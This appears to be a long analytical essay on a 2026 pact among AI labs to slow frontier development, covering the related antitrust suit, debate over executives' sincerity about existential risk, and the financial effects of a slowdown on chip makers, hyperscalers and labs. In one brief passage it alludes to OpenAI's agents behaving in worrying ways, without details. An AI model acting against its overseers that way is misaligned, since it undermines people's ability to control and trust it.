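Four subscribers to AI services took the argument to court on 18 September 2026. They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, of agreeing to restrain trade in violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act. They want triple damages and a court order against the agreement, and hope to represent paying subscribers across the country.

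Antitrust plaintiffs usually point to a price increase, but no price rose in this case. The subscribers argue that they pay for a company's best models and for steady improvements, so if the companies agree to improve their models more slowly, customers get less for the same monthly fee. In their complaint, they call this a "quality-adjusted overcharge" (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They concede that the alleged agreement is too recent to have affected any product on sale, but argue that it has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release models.

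Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, and have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance. They see his request for an antitrust waiver as a sign that the companies understood the legal risk, and Altman's statement that OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption as proof of intent. They also cite Lehane, who confirmed on 15 September that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

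By 3 October the companies had received the complaint but had not answered it. Their responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the court had scheduled a first case conference for 23 December. No judge had ruled on the allegations or decided whether the four plaintiffs could represent other subscribers.

A victory for the plaintiffs wouldn't show that anyone exaggerated the danger. As Stan notes, the complaint doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and an agreement based on sincere concern can still be illegal. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, sounds more alarmed about AI than most of the defendants. Huamani (2026) quotes him in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* as saying that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety.

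The suit also makes Sacks's challenge look odd, because he told the labs they could agree among themselves not to build superintelligence, and within days these plaintiffs sued them over a much milder agreement. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. But Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has said "there is no world" in which he would grant the exemption, and Sacks regards the request for regulation as regulatory capture. The remaining option is for each lab to slow down alone, which is the only one that would plainly lose it customers.

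The facts don't fully support the claim that the labs are acting as a cartel. A cartel works badly when important competitors stay outside it, and neither Meta nor any Chinese developer joined. Global Times reports that Chinese models account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and that American start-ups already use them to save money. If so, customers could leave a cartel of American labs fairly easily, which weakens the newspaper's own accusation.

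A critic could answer that Amodei is trying to close this gap. He wants to keep limits on chip exports to China, act against distillation (training a model on another model's answers) and eventually bring China under similar limits on pace. Outside evaluators would also be useful to a cartel, because its members need a way to catch cheating. But all of these measures would serve a genuine safety agreement equally well, so they aren't evidence for either explanation.

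The labs' spending is more informative. Global Times lists Anthropic's contracts for computing power, including more than $100 billion promised to Amazon over ten years and $45 billion to the data centre company Nscale, and calls them proof that the company doesn't intend to slow down. The contracts also weaken the cartel argument, because a company that planned to profit by training less would have little reason to commit to so much computing power first, unless it expected to need nearly all of it to serve customers.

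### Distant dangers and present harms

Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, that AI executives draw attention to enormous future dangers so that present ones look small. He argues that this is new, and writes that even the nuclear industry always minimised the risk of a catastrophe. Critics who accuse executives of playing the danger down start from the same history of tobacco but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Kayser-Bril traces the tobacco industry's requests for more research to a meeting of cigarette executives at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953.

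Kayser-Bril's main example is the European Union's AI Act. In early 2023, politicians were negotiating the law with discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information in mind. Then some executives, including Musk, signed the March 2023 pause letter, but none of them paused. In May, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated that statement's words in a speech and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that companies had helped draw up in the United States. Kayser-Bril says she later pushed to weaken much of the Act. He doubts that the executives planned this at a secret meeting and thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

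The AI Act fits this argument poorly, though the sequence of events is suggestive. The Act took effect in 2024 with rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. It also imposed duties on makers of large general-purpose models. Those duties were not in the Commission's 2021 proposal, and alarm about powerful models probably helped to get them added. When the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk uses, it cited simplification and late technical standards. Those are the industry's usual arguments, and they don't depend on fear of extinction. The pause letter is also weak evidence, because it called for every lab to pause together, and Altman, Amodei and Hassabis never signed it.

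In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public from AI's present harms. They ran three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more whichever headlines they read. This is decent evidence about voters, but a legislature might behave differently because its time for hearings is limited.

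The distraction argument and the argument about rivals' costs seem to conflict. According to the first, fear of catastrophe spares the labs from regulation, while according to the second, it brings regulation they can profit from. Both could be true if the labs want rules for future models but want to avoid rules on copyright, privacy and discrimination, which would affect what they sell now. An outsider could check this by looking at whether a lab that warns of catastrophe also opposes laws that would affect its current products.

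Trump and Sacks have a similar disagreement. Sacks thinks regulation would entrench the leading labs, while Trump said that strong rules would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy" and wondered why the labs' leaders were asking for them. Each could be right about a different law, since a light set of tests that the leading labs already pass might well protect them, while strict liability for whatever their models do might ruin them. The wording of a lab's proposals, such as the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, is therefore better evidence about its motives than how frightened its chief executive sounds.

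## The view that the executives mostly mean what they say

Alexander argues that an executive who invented his fears to help his company would have had no reason to voice them before the company existed. He uses this argument against every theory that treats the labs' warnings as a plot, and he calls those theories "clearly false". He also argues that experts without a company are just as worried as the executives, and that such a plot would be incredibly dumb.

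### Warnings that came before the companies

Amodei's record goes back furthest. On 27 October 2013, before OpenAI existed and more than seven years before Anthropic did, he joined a discussion about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the danger of superintelligent AI. He was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and he came partly as a critic. The edited transcript (MIRI, 2014) opens with Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, saying that he, Amodei and a Stanford student often complained to each other about the institute's bad strategies. Amodei could have shared MIRI's worry while disagreeing about what to do, but the meeting is better evidence that he took the subject seriously than that he expected a disaster.

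By 2017 his position was clearer. *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, a set of interview notes from July 2017, describes him as a machine learning researcher concerned about AI risk. He worked at OpenAI, which was still a non-profit and had no shares to give him. That month he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he mainly worked on safety, in a team of two. On the podcast, which Alexander quotes, Amodei also said he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they would cooperate instead. Critics who think he designed the 2026 slowdown around Anthropic's share sale have to explain why he wanted something similar nine years earlier.

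Altman also warned about AI early, as the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) describes in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI's formal launch, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June, while setting up OpenAI, he said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but that "there'll be great companies" in the meantime. Musk was warning about AI by 2014, nine years before he started xAI.

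The fear that AI poses an existential risk is older than any of these executives' careers. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, trace part of it to I. J. Good, a mathematician who suggested in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own intelligence might do so repeatedly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who stood to earn money from book sales but had no AI company, developed the argument in *Superintelligence* in 2014.

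Alexander's main evidence for what outsiders think today is a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted the field to give safety research more priority. Evidently, people without shares in a lab can also be afraid of AI. Supporting Alexander's stronger claim, that insiders are no more alarmed than outsiders, would require a survey that asked both groups the same questions.

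He also lists people who left the labs and kept warning. Paul Christiano, Amodei's colleague on that two-person safety team, left OpenAI in 2021 and later estimated a 50% chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level. Kokotajlo, who risked losing his OpenAI shares, puts the chance of doom at about 80%. Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. These people are hard to accuse of raising the alarm for profit, but their warnings are only weak evidence that the executives who stayed and kept their shares are sincere.

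One of Amodei's critics unintentionally supports Alexander's point that a plot would be dumb. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) repeats Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, but also reports another critic's complaint that Amodei has turned the public against AI, encouraging opposition to data centres and making business harder for AI companies. Both critics could be right if the bad publicity hurts the whole industry and only Anthropic gains from the rules, but that would be a roundabout way to make money.

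### What the heads of the largest companies say

In December 2024, when nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, Lovely checked whether the heads of the largest technology companies were spreading fear of AI in their public statements. Musk was the only one who had said outright that AI might end humanity. Most of the others dismissed the idea or avoided it. If such fear served the industry, they should have been spreading it.

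| Executive | Date | Position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 2016 | Called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid |
| Jeff Bezos, Amazon | 2018 | Called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | April 2023 | Said that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | June 2023 | Said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence |
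| Tim Cook, Apple | June 2023 | Called for regulation when an interviewer asked about extinction, but didn't answer the question |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | November 2023 | Compared AI to a microwave oven and said he had never worried about it |
| Andy Jassy, Amazon | April 2024 | Praised AI's benefits to shareholders and didn't mention extinction |

Lovely's survey is a close reading of quotations he collected, so it depends on what interviewers happened to ask. Some of the positions are also less firm than they look. A reader pointed out in a comment on the essay that Nadella had said in February 2023 that runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened. In the same magazine profile as the microwave remark, Huang said that no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop.

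Still, the pattern is very hard to reconcile with an industry-wide campaign of fear. It is much weaker evidence about Anthropic and OpenAI, which might profit from alarm even if Apple and Amazon do not. It also fits the view that money leads executives to play the danger down, which Lovely partly shares. He thinks the founders of the leading labs were sincere from the start, but that investors, lawyers and the fear of regulation made them sound more cheerful as their companies grew. Altman said in November 2023 that he didn't think we were all going to go extinct, and Amodei's 14,000-word essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, was about how well things could go. Lovely therefore gives more weight to what they said a decade ago.

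A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Altman's record also fits the explanation that he exaggerated the danger to win support for OpenAI and later played it down. Both explanations fit the years to 2024 about equally well, but neither would have led anyone to expect him to support a slowdown in September 2026. Lovely could reply that the behaviour of OpenAI's own agents that summer revived an old and genuine worry, while a cynic could say that Altman had found a new way to benefit from expressing it.

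Lovely also asked an employee of one of the labs whether the founders took the risk seriously. The employee had discussed it with nearly all of them in private and thought it was "usually" a genuine concern. The employee, who is anonymous, has a conflict of interest too, but the account is at least some evidence of what the founders say in private.

### The claim that talk of extinction is a distraction

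Kayser-Bril's charge that warnings of extinction distract from present harms would matter even if the warnings were sincere. Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt this argument from newspaper articles, blog posts and interviews so that they could examine each step. Its first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment
- it lets technology executives dominate the debate on AI policy while they argue for self-regulation
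- it leads companies to steer public discussion towards future risks
- it leads politicians to write laws about future AI

The second premise is that anything with these effects distracts people from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the previous year's total. But they find no evidence that fear attracted the money, and think it more likely that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. Extra money would also not necessarily distract from present harms, because some of it could pay for work on them.

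Executives are prominent in the debate, but so are the academics, politicians and philanthropists who signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside them. Swoboda and colleagues add that executives have dominated policy debates in many industries, usually by playing down risks. They accept that a campaign for self-regulation can distract from present harms, but attribute such campaigns to ordinary commercial behaviour. The point about self-regulation is dated in any case, since OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for a federal law by September 2026.

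The evidence on how companies frame the discussion is thinner. Swoboda and colleagues cite Pichai, who called biased images from Google's Gemini model "unacceptable" in February 2024 and took the feature offline, but this was a single incident at one company. They also cite whistleblowers who complained to the US securities regulator that OpenAI's staff agreements stopped employees from reporting safety risks, which suggests that the company wanted less discussion of every kind of harm. Their best argument is that a company that frightens people about future AI will probably make them more suspicious of the AI it already sells, and so invite more regulation now.

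California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk, and President Joe Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. This evidence is also dated, because California passed its law on frontier AI a year later. But that law left the deepfake rules in place, so it supports the first half of the argument, that politicians now legislate about future AI, but not the second.

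The second premise depends on attention being fixed. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that it is, because concern about one danger can make people more curious about others. They concede some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about discrimination might want developers to remove biased material from their training data, which may do nothing to stop a system from escaping human control.

The paper finds little support for the claims behind the argument that talk of extinction is a distraction. One of its seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the March 2023 pause letter, so the paper has its own conflict of interest, which it discloses beside his name. It also examines the effects of talking about extinction rather than the motives for it, so an executive could still be trying to distract people and failing. But if the tactic works as badly as the paper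 finds, a clever, cynical executive would probably have dropped it by now.

### Rivals who each think they should win

In September 2026, two economists who share the blog Marginal Revolution wrote about the executives' motives. In *What Regulatory Capture Actually Looks Like*, Alex Tabarrok denied that the standard model of regulatory capture fits the labs. Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, agreed and offered another model.

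The Alpena News gives the standard account of regulatory capture, in which a company that can't repeal a law takes control of the people who enforce it. The labs are instead asking for a new law. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide* (2026) notes that Amodei proposed more power for regulators only months after the Trump administration targeted his company. A company that planned to control its regulator would presumably wait for a friendlier one, though a new law would also outlast the current administration. Carney also rejects the word "capture" but calls the result "regulatory robbery", so rejecting the standard account doesn't by itself clear the labs.

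Cowen relies on *The AGI Chronicles*, a forthcoming book by Kevin Roose about the rivalry between Amodei, Altman and Musk. Each thinks the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI, and each believes the world would do best if his own company won. Cowen thinks it is too cynical to suppose that they care only about money, since they already have plenty. He writes that people should believe them when they claim altruistic motives, even though self-interest would lead them to act the same way. In his view, they worry about safety but worry even more about losing the race. His evidence is that their spending on computing kept rising while they talked of slowing down.

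This account of the lab chiefs is more generous than Sacks's, but it still implies that they are strongly biased. Cowen says that they are selfish "along the metric of power", by which he means the ability to get things done, not necessarily coercion. Power is a private gain, so an executive who wants it has a conflict of interest when advising the public on who should have it.

The bias can do harm even if nobody in the race cares about money. Suppose three lab chiefs are equally likely to win, and each believes that the chance of catastrophe is 5% if he wins and 20% if a rival does. At most one of them can be right that his own lab is the safest. Each puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 15%. If one chief skips a safety check, he thinks the risk from his own lab rises to 8%, but his chance of winning doubles to two in three, so the overall chance falls to 12%. He therefore skips the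 check for the sake of safety. If his rivals reason in the same way, their chances of winning stay equal and the risk from every lab rises by three points, which brings the overall chance to 18%.

In some ways power is a worse source of bias than money. An executive can sell his shares or give them away, as a judge can before a trial, but he can't as readily get rid of his belief that he is the right person to win. That belief also gives him a noble justification for every shortcut, which a merely greedy man would lack. Cowen's observation that the three are already rich is weaker evidence than it seems, because they need enormous sums to buy computing power. An executive who wants power will therefore act much like one who wants money, and outsiders will have trouble telling them apart.

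AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian legislators that people in the industry have a mixture of motives, including the desire to make "tons of money" and the belief that somebody else will build the technology anyway, according to openparliament.ca. He added that some of them want AI to replace humanity as the next step in evolution. Lovely reports that Google's co-founder Larry Page holds a similar view and has privately dismissed efforts to prevent extinction as "sentimental nonsense". If the reports are accurate, Page is sincere in this view.

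### Executives who see little danger

If Amodei deserves the benefit of the doubt, so does Huang. He told the magazine profile's author that he knew how AI worked and that "all it's doing is processing data". Someone who believes this can run a chip company with a clear conscience, and Lovely's essay records no earlier period in which Huang was afraid of AI. On this view, he has looked at the same technology as Hinton and reached a different conclusion, as many computer scientists have, and isn't concealing a danger he privately recognises.

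Zuckerberg's case is more mixed. His dismissal of the danger goes back at least to 2016, so he didn't invent it to resist the 2026 slowdown. But Lovely also retells a story from *Genius Makers*, a book by the journalist Cade Metz. In 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting, hoping to get him to tone down his warnings, and brought along Facebook researchers, including Yann LeCun. According to Metz, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that Facebook's sudden push into AI would harm the world. He may well have sincerely believed that Musk was talking nonsense, but he also had a business reason to quieten him.

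The argument from history is harder to apply to the optimists. Amodei and Altman spoke before they had AI companies, but Zuckerberg and Bezos already ran companies that invested in AI when they gave the opinions Lovely quotes, so nobody can compare those opinions with what they thought before they had a stake in AI. The lack of an earlier record isn't much evidence against their sincerity, because few people were asking internet entrepreneurs about superintelligence in the 1990s.

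Swoboda and colleagues point out that Hinton and LeCun assess the risk so differently that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. Even if they are all sincere, that doesn't show whether AI is dangerous. It also doesn't show that they are safe to leave in charge. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport treats the labs' staff as true believers in something false. He calls for intervention because of their beliefs, and considers them "far too weird" to act reasonably.

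### Old beliefs and new proposals

The early record is good evidence that Amodei, Altman and Musk didn't make up the danger to protect their companies, but it is much weaker evidence about their motives for what they want done now. A person can worry sincerely for thirteen years and still choose, from several remedies that all seem reasonable, the one that suits his business. Dayen (2026) argues in *Will an AI Slowdown Tank the Economy?* that slowing down is in Anthropic's and OpenAI's financial interest, and nothing Amodei said in 2013 or 2017 contradicts this. His hope that labs would cooperate does predate Anthropic. But the details of his present plan, such as limits on chip exports and an antitrust waiver, don't appear in the 2017 remarks that Alexander quotes, and a financial interest would be most likely to affect such details.

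A stake can also result from a belief. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) recalls that the investment advice he got from people worried about AI safety was mostly optimistic, and that "buy Nvidia" paid off well. Anyone who expects AI to become extremely powerful has a reason both to fear it and to own part of it. That belief can lead a frightened person to buy AI shares without any dishonesty, although motivated reasoning may then protect the belief. Early statements can't settle how strongly money affects sincere judgement, which is a question for experiments.

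The founders' most profitable belief was that they should build AI themselves because it is dangerous. Bostrom and many others also thought AI was dangerous, but didn't earn much from that belief. The founders decided they should build it at about the time they started their companies, so the argument from history can't show that they would have reached the same conclusion with nothing to gain. They may still be right, because if somebody else would build the technology anyway, a careful lab in the lead could be better than a careless one. But Christiano and Coxon, who shared their fear, decided to leave.

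## Who gains and who loses money from a slowdown

Sacks and Dayen think Anthropic would profit from a slowdown, while Nvidia, Huang's company, could lose sales in one. These can both be true because AI companies earn money at different points in a chain of purchases. A frontier lab rents computing power from a hyperscaler, a company such as Amazon or Microsoft that runs data centres on a very large scale. The hyperscaler pays builders for data centres and buys chips from Nvidia and its competitors. Some of these companies earn money from existing computing power, while others earn it only when someone orders more.

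### Chip makers and data centre builders

Chip makers have the most to lose, because their sales depend on how fast the world's stock of chips grows. Suppose, for example, that cloud companies own 10 million AI chips and replace a fifth of them every year.

| Yearly growth of the stock | Replacement chips | Additional chips | Total sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 2 million | 4 million | 6 million |
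| 20% | 2 million | 2 million | 4 million |
| None | 2 million | 0 | 2 million |

Halving the growth rate cuts the chip maker's sales by a third, and ending growth cuts them by two-thirds. Economists call this the accelerator effect. The cloud companies still run all 10 million chips and can charge customers for them. The real drop in chip sales would probably be slower and smaller, because customers order chips well ahead and need many of them to serve existing users, and pacing would not restrict that use.

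Nvidia's share price also depends heavily on forecasts. The shares rose 8.74% on 27 August, adding $441.5 billion to the company's value, after it forecast revenue growth of about 70% for its 2028 financial year, according to *“AI Slowdown” Hits Chip Stocks* (Zheng Xutong, 2026), a Chinese-language report for the business news site Yicai. A slowdown that made the forecast look doubtful could presumably erase much of that gain.

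Nvidia loses money if fear of AI leads its customers to build less, but it gains if they respond by buying more AI. In the week before Amodei's essay, Huang said cybersecurity would probably become AI's next major use, because companies would need AI tools to defend themselves against AI attacks.

Data centre builders face a similar fall in orders, but with more debt. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By 30 June it had also signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started. Other companies own the buildings and equipment, and they can borrow to pay for them because Anthropic has promised to pay rent.

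Debt magnifies any loss. If a builder owns $10 billion of data centres and owes $8 billion, its shareholders' stake is worth $2 billion. A 10% fall in the data centres' value wipes out half of that. A signed lease protects the builder for as long as the tenant can pay. A builder with long leases could therefore get through a short slowdown fairly comfortably, but one that built before finding tenants could not.

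### Hyperscalers

Hyperscalers might make more money in a slowdown, at least for a few years. Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, argued in an interview for *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) that if AI keeps improving quickly, Microsoft, Amazon and Google have to keep building data centres to meet demand. If progress slows, they can stop adding capacity and collect the returns on what they have already built. Luria compared this to Amazon's cutback in warehouse construction after the pandemic, when its cash flow surged because it kept using the warehouses it had.

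Suppose a hypothetical company gets $150 billion of cash a year from its operations and spends $140 billion of it on new data centres, leaving $10 billion. If it cut that spending to $60 billion and kept its customers, it would have $90 billion left, but builders and chip makers would lose $80 billion in revenue.

Luria's prediction that the hyperscalers would "just all stop building data centers" goes too far for companies that have already sold capacity they have yet to build. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filings for its share sale commit it to minimum payments of about $121 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity, so a slowdown wouldn't cancel them. But it pays only as the cloud companies deliver the capacity, so they may have to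 keep building to get paid.

Forlini (2026) points out in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Google, Amazon and Microsoft are also investors in Anthropic, customers for its models and competitors with models of their own. A slowdown could save them money on construction, lower the value of their Anthropic shares and help them compete with the lab.

Meta doesn't depend on renting out computing power the way the other three do, so it would gain from a slowdown mostly by spending less. By Luria's reasoning, Zuckerberg gave up a financial benefit when he declined to support one. He might still have been following Meta's interest, because a lab that is behind benefits most if its rivals slow down and it doesn't.

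### Frontier labs before and after a share sale

The cartel argument assumes that labs would save on training while still earning revenue from existing models. But part of a lab's computing bill doesn't fall when it trains less, because it has committed to pay for capacity years ahead. Anthropic disclosed such commitments in October 2026 in its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public.

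Press reports gave totals for Anthropic's compute commitments that seem to contradict each other. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, reported $417 billion, while Forlini included later contracts and reported up to $567 billion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), put the total at roughly $800 billion. The highest figure, $900.9 billion, comes from an amended filing of 10 November, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

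| Total | What it counts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $276.2 billion | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft alone | Sean |
| $321.4 billion | Leases that Anthropic had signed by 30 June but that had not started | Global Data Center Hub |
| $417 billion | Computing and infrastructure contracts that start in 2026 or 2027 and last between 1 and 20 years | Forlini; Hoffman and colleagues |
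| $542 billion to $567 billion | The $417 billion plus $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031 | Forlini |
| About $800 billion | A rounded total for computing, based on the October filing | Mowshowitz |
| $900.9 billion | All purchase and lease obligations up to 2045, most of them for computing | EconoTimes |

These totals overlap, so adding them together would count some of the money twice. The dates matter more than the total for judging what a slowdown would cost. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. It expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

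Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. Four quarters at that level would bring in about $67 billion, slightly less than the payments due in the year, and the company would still have salaries to pay. It had $131 billion on hand, so it was in no immediate danger, but it needs to keep growing. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's customers can leave at any time while its obligations stay fixed.

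Amodei has said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, which it estimates it has about a 90% chance of beating. The company might still meet that plan in a joint slowdown that left customers with no better models to switch to, but a long pause by Anthropic alone could be ruinous if customers left for stronger models.

Once a lab sells shares to the public, its leaders and staff feel the financial effect of what they say sooner. While Anthropic was private, investors set its value in occasional funding rounds, the last of them in the spring at the equivalent of $58.90 a share. A frightening essay could affect the next round, but it didn't move the share price the next morning. OpenAI is still private, and investors still value it this way.

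Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*), and its shares closed that day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Employees could sell 10% of their shares immediately (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). A listing gives staff reason to care about the share price every day, rather than mainly on one future date, but it also lets them reduce their exposure by selling.

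### Venture investors

A venture capital fund buys shares in young companies and hopes to sell them at a profit within about ten years, so it loses from delay even if the companies end up worth just as much. A fund that triples its money in five years earns about 25% a year. If a slowdown postpones the sale by two years, the return falls to 17% a year.

How a slowdown would affect a venture fund depends mainly on what the fund owns. A fund that holds shares in a leading lab has much the same exposure as the lab's founders. A fund with stakes in start-ups that build products on other companies' models might welcome a slowdown, since the next model would be less likely to make those products obsolete. A fund that backs a challenger gains if only the leaders slow down but loses if the limits apply to everyone. Andreessen Horowitz and Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, each hold stakes in many different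 companies, so outsiders can't easily say whether a slowdown would cost either of them money overall.

### Safety laws and federal preemption

A regulator's power to delay a product could cost a large lab far more than tests and paperwork. If a new model would bring in an extra $20 billion a year, each month of delay would cost the lab about $1.7 billion. So shareholders should care more about whether a law lets a regulator delay a release than about how many reports it requires.

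Federal preemption means a US federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress could replace the state laws with stricter rules, weaker ones or none at all, so preemption is a separate question from safety law. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft a federal law overriding them.

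| | A safety law for frontier models | Federal preemption of state AI laws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip makers | Little direct cost, but fewer sales if the law delays large training runs | Almost no direct effect |
| Data centre builders | Higher security costs, which they may pass on to tenants | Little effect if states keep control of land and electricity |
| Hyperscalers | Some cost for those with their own frontier models, small beside their revenue | Savings from following one set of rules for products sold nationwide |
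| Frontier labs | Compliance costs, and lost revenue if a regulator delays a release | A gain if the federal rules are weaker than the state ones, a loss if they are stricter |
| Venture investors | Little cost while their start-ups stay below the law's size threshold | Often the largest saving relative to revenue, since small firms can least afford to follow many states' rules |

Trump's order told officials to leave state rules on data centre infrastructure alone, apart from general reforms to permits. Preemption on those terms would do little to help a builder whose project faces local opposition, or Nvidia, whose main regulatory exposure is to export controls, which are already federal. Amodei wants to keep those controls, so Huang has a more direct financial reason to oppose that part of Amodei's plan than to oppose outside evaluators at Anthropic.

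### Share prices on 14 September 2026

Amodei's essay appeared on a Saturday, so investors first traded on it on Monday 14 September. By mid-morning, Roytburg reported, Nvidia had fallen more than 3%, while Intel, AMD and Marvell were down between 5% and 6%. Alphabet had risen almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta roughly 1.4%, but Amazon had fallen about 1.6%.

By the close, Nvidia was down 3.36%, according to Zheng, a loss of $176.6 billion that left it worth $5.08 trillion. Broadcom had lost 4.77%, Micron 5.25% and the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML 7.25%. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, had lost only 0.56%. Morning and closing prices aren't directly comparable, because shares can recover within hours. AMD closed down 4.4%, a smaller loss than in the morning. The rises in Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are morning figures and may not have lasted.

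The split between companies that sell chips and companies that buy them roughly fits Luria's account. Amazon is an exception, though it did better than the chip makers. That day's rise in oil prices may also have hurt it, because its retail business relies on a huge delivery operation.

Dan Ives, a technology analyst, thought investors were wrong to expect less spending. He wrote on X that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta, software companies and other model developers would use the time to catch up. China wasn't slowing down, and the Chinese lab Z.AI had raised another $5 billion that weekend. If Ives is right, Nvidia would replace some customers with others, and the hyperscalers couldn't safely stop building.

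Luria also doubted that a slowdown was under way, because no lab had announced a halt to training. He was describing who would lose money if one took place, which is consistent with Ives's view that the loss is unlikely.

Economists use a method called an event study to separate the effect of a piece of news from the general movement of the market. They calculate an abnormal return, the part of a share's movement that the market doesn't explain:

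abnormal return = actual return − beta × market return

Beta measures how strongly a share usually moves with the market. A share with a beta of 1.7 tends to fall 1.7% when the market falls 1%. Assuming that figure for Nvidia, and using the Nasdaq as the market, the calculation for the closing prices is:

−3.36% − (1.7 × −0.56%) = −3.36% + 0.95% ≈ −2.4%

Nvidia was worth about $5.26 trillion before the fall, so 2.4% is roughly $127 billion. The market's decline accounts for the other $50 billion. The result isn't very sensitive to the assumed beta, since a beta of 1 gives −2.8% and a beta of 2.5 gives −2.0%. But Nvidia is a large part of the Nasdaq, so subtracting the index also removes a little of the effect the method is meant to measure.

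Nvidia's fall of only 2.4%, on news that could end its growth, makes sense if the news made investors think a slowdown was slightly more likely. If they thought a real slowdown would halve the company's value, a 2.4% fall would mean they had raised the likelihood of one by about 5 percentage points. That would be consistent with many of them sharing Luria's doubts.

Huang held about 812 million Nvidia shares, most of them indirectly, when he reported to the securities regulator on 20 March 2026, according to *List of insiders holdings for NVIDIA CORP*, a compilation of such reports. That was around 3.3% of the company, based on the roughly 24.3 billion shares it had in late 2025. If he still held all of them in September, he lost about $5.9 billion on paper that day, of which about $4.2 billion was abnormal.

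### Why one day proves little

Other news reached the market on 14 September. Brent crude oil climbed above $108 a barrel after the Houthis stepped up their attacks in the Middle East. The yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 5%, and investors increasingly expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. Higher rates reduce what investors will pay today for profits that are years away, which hurts fast-growing companies most. Beta corrects for the average effect of such news on the market, but not for any extra effect on chip shares.

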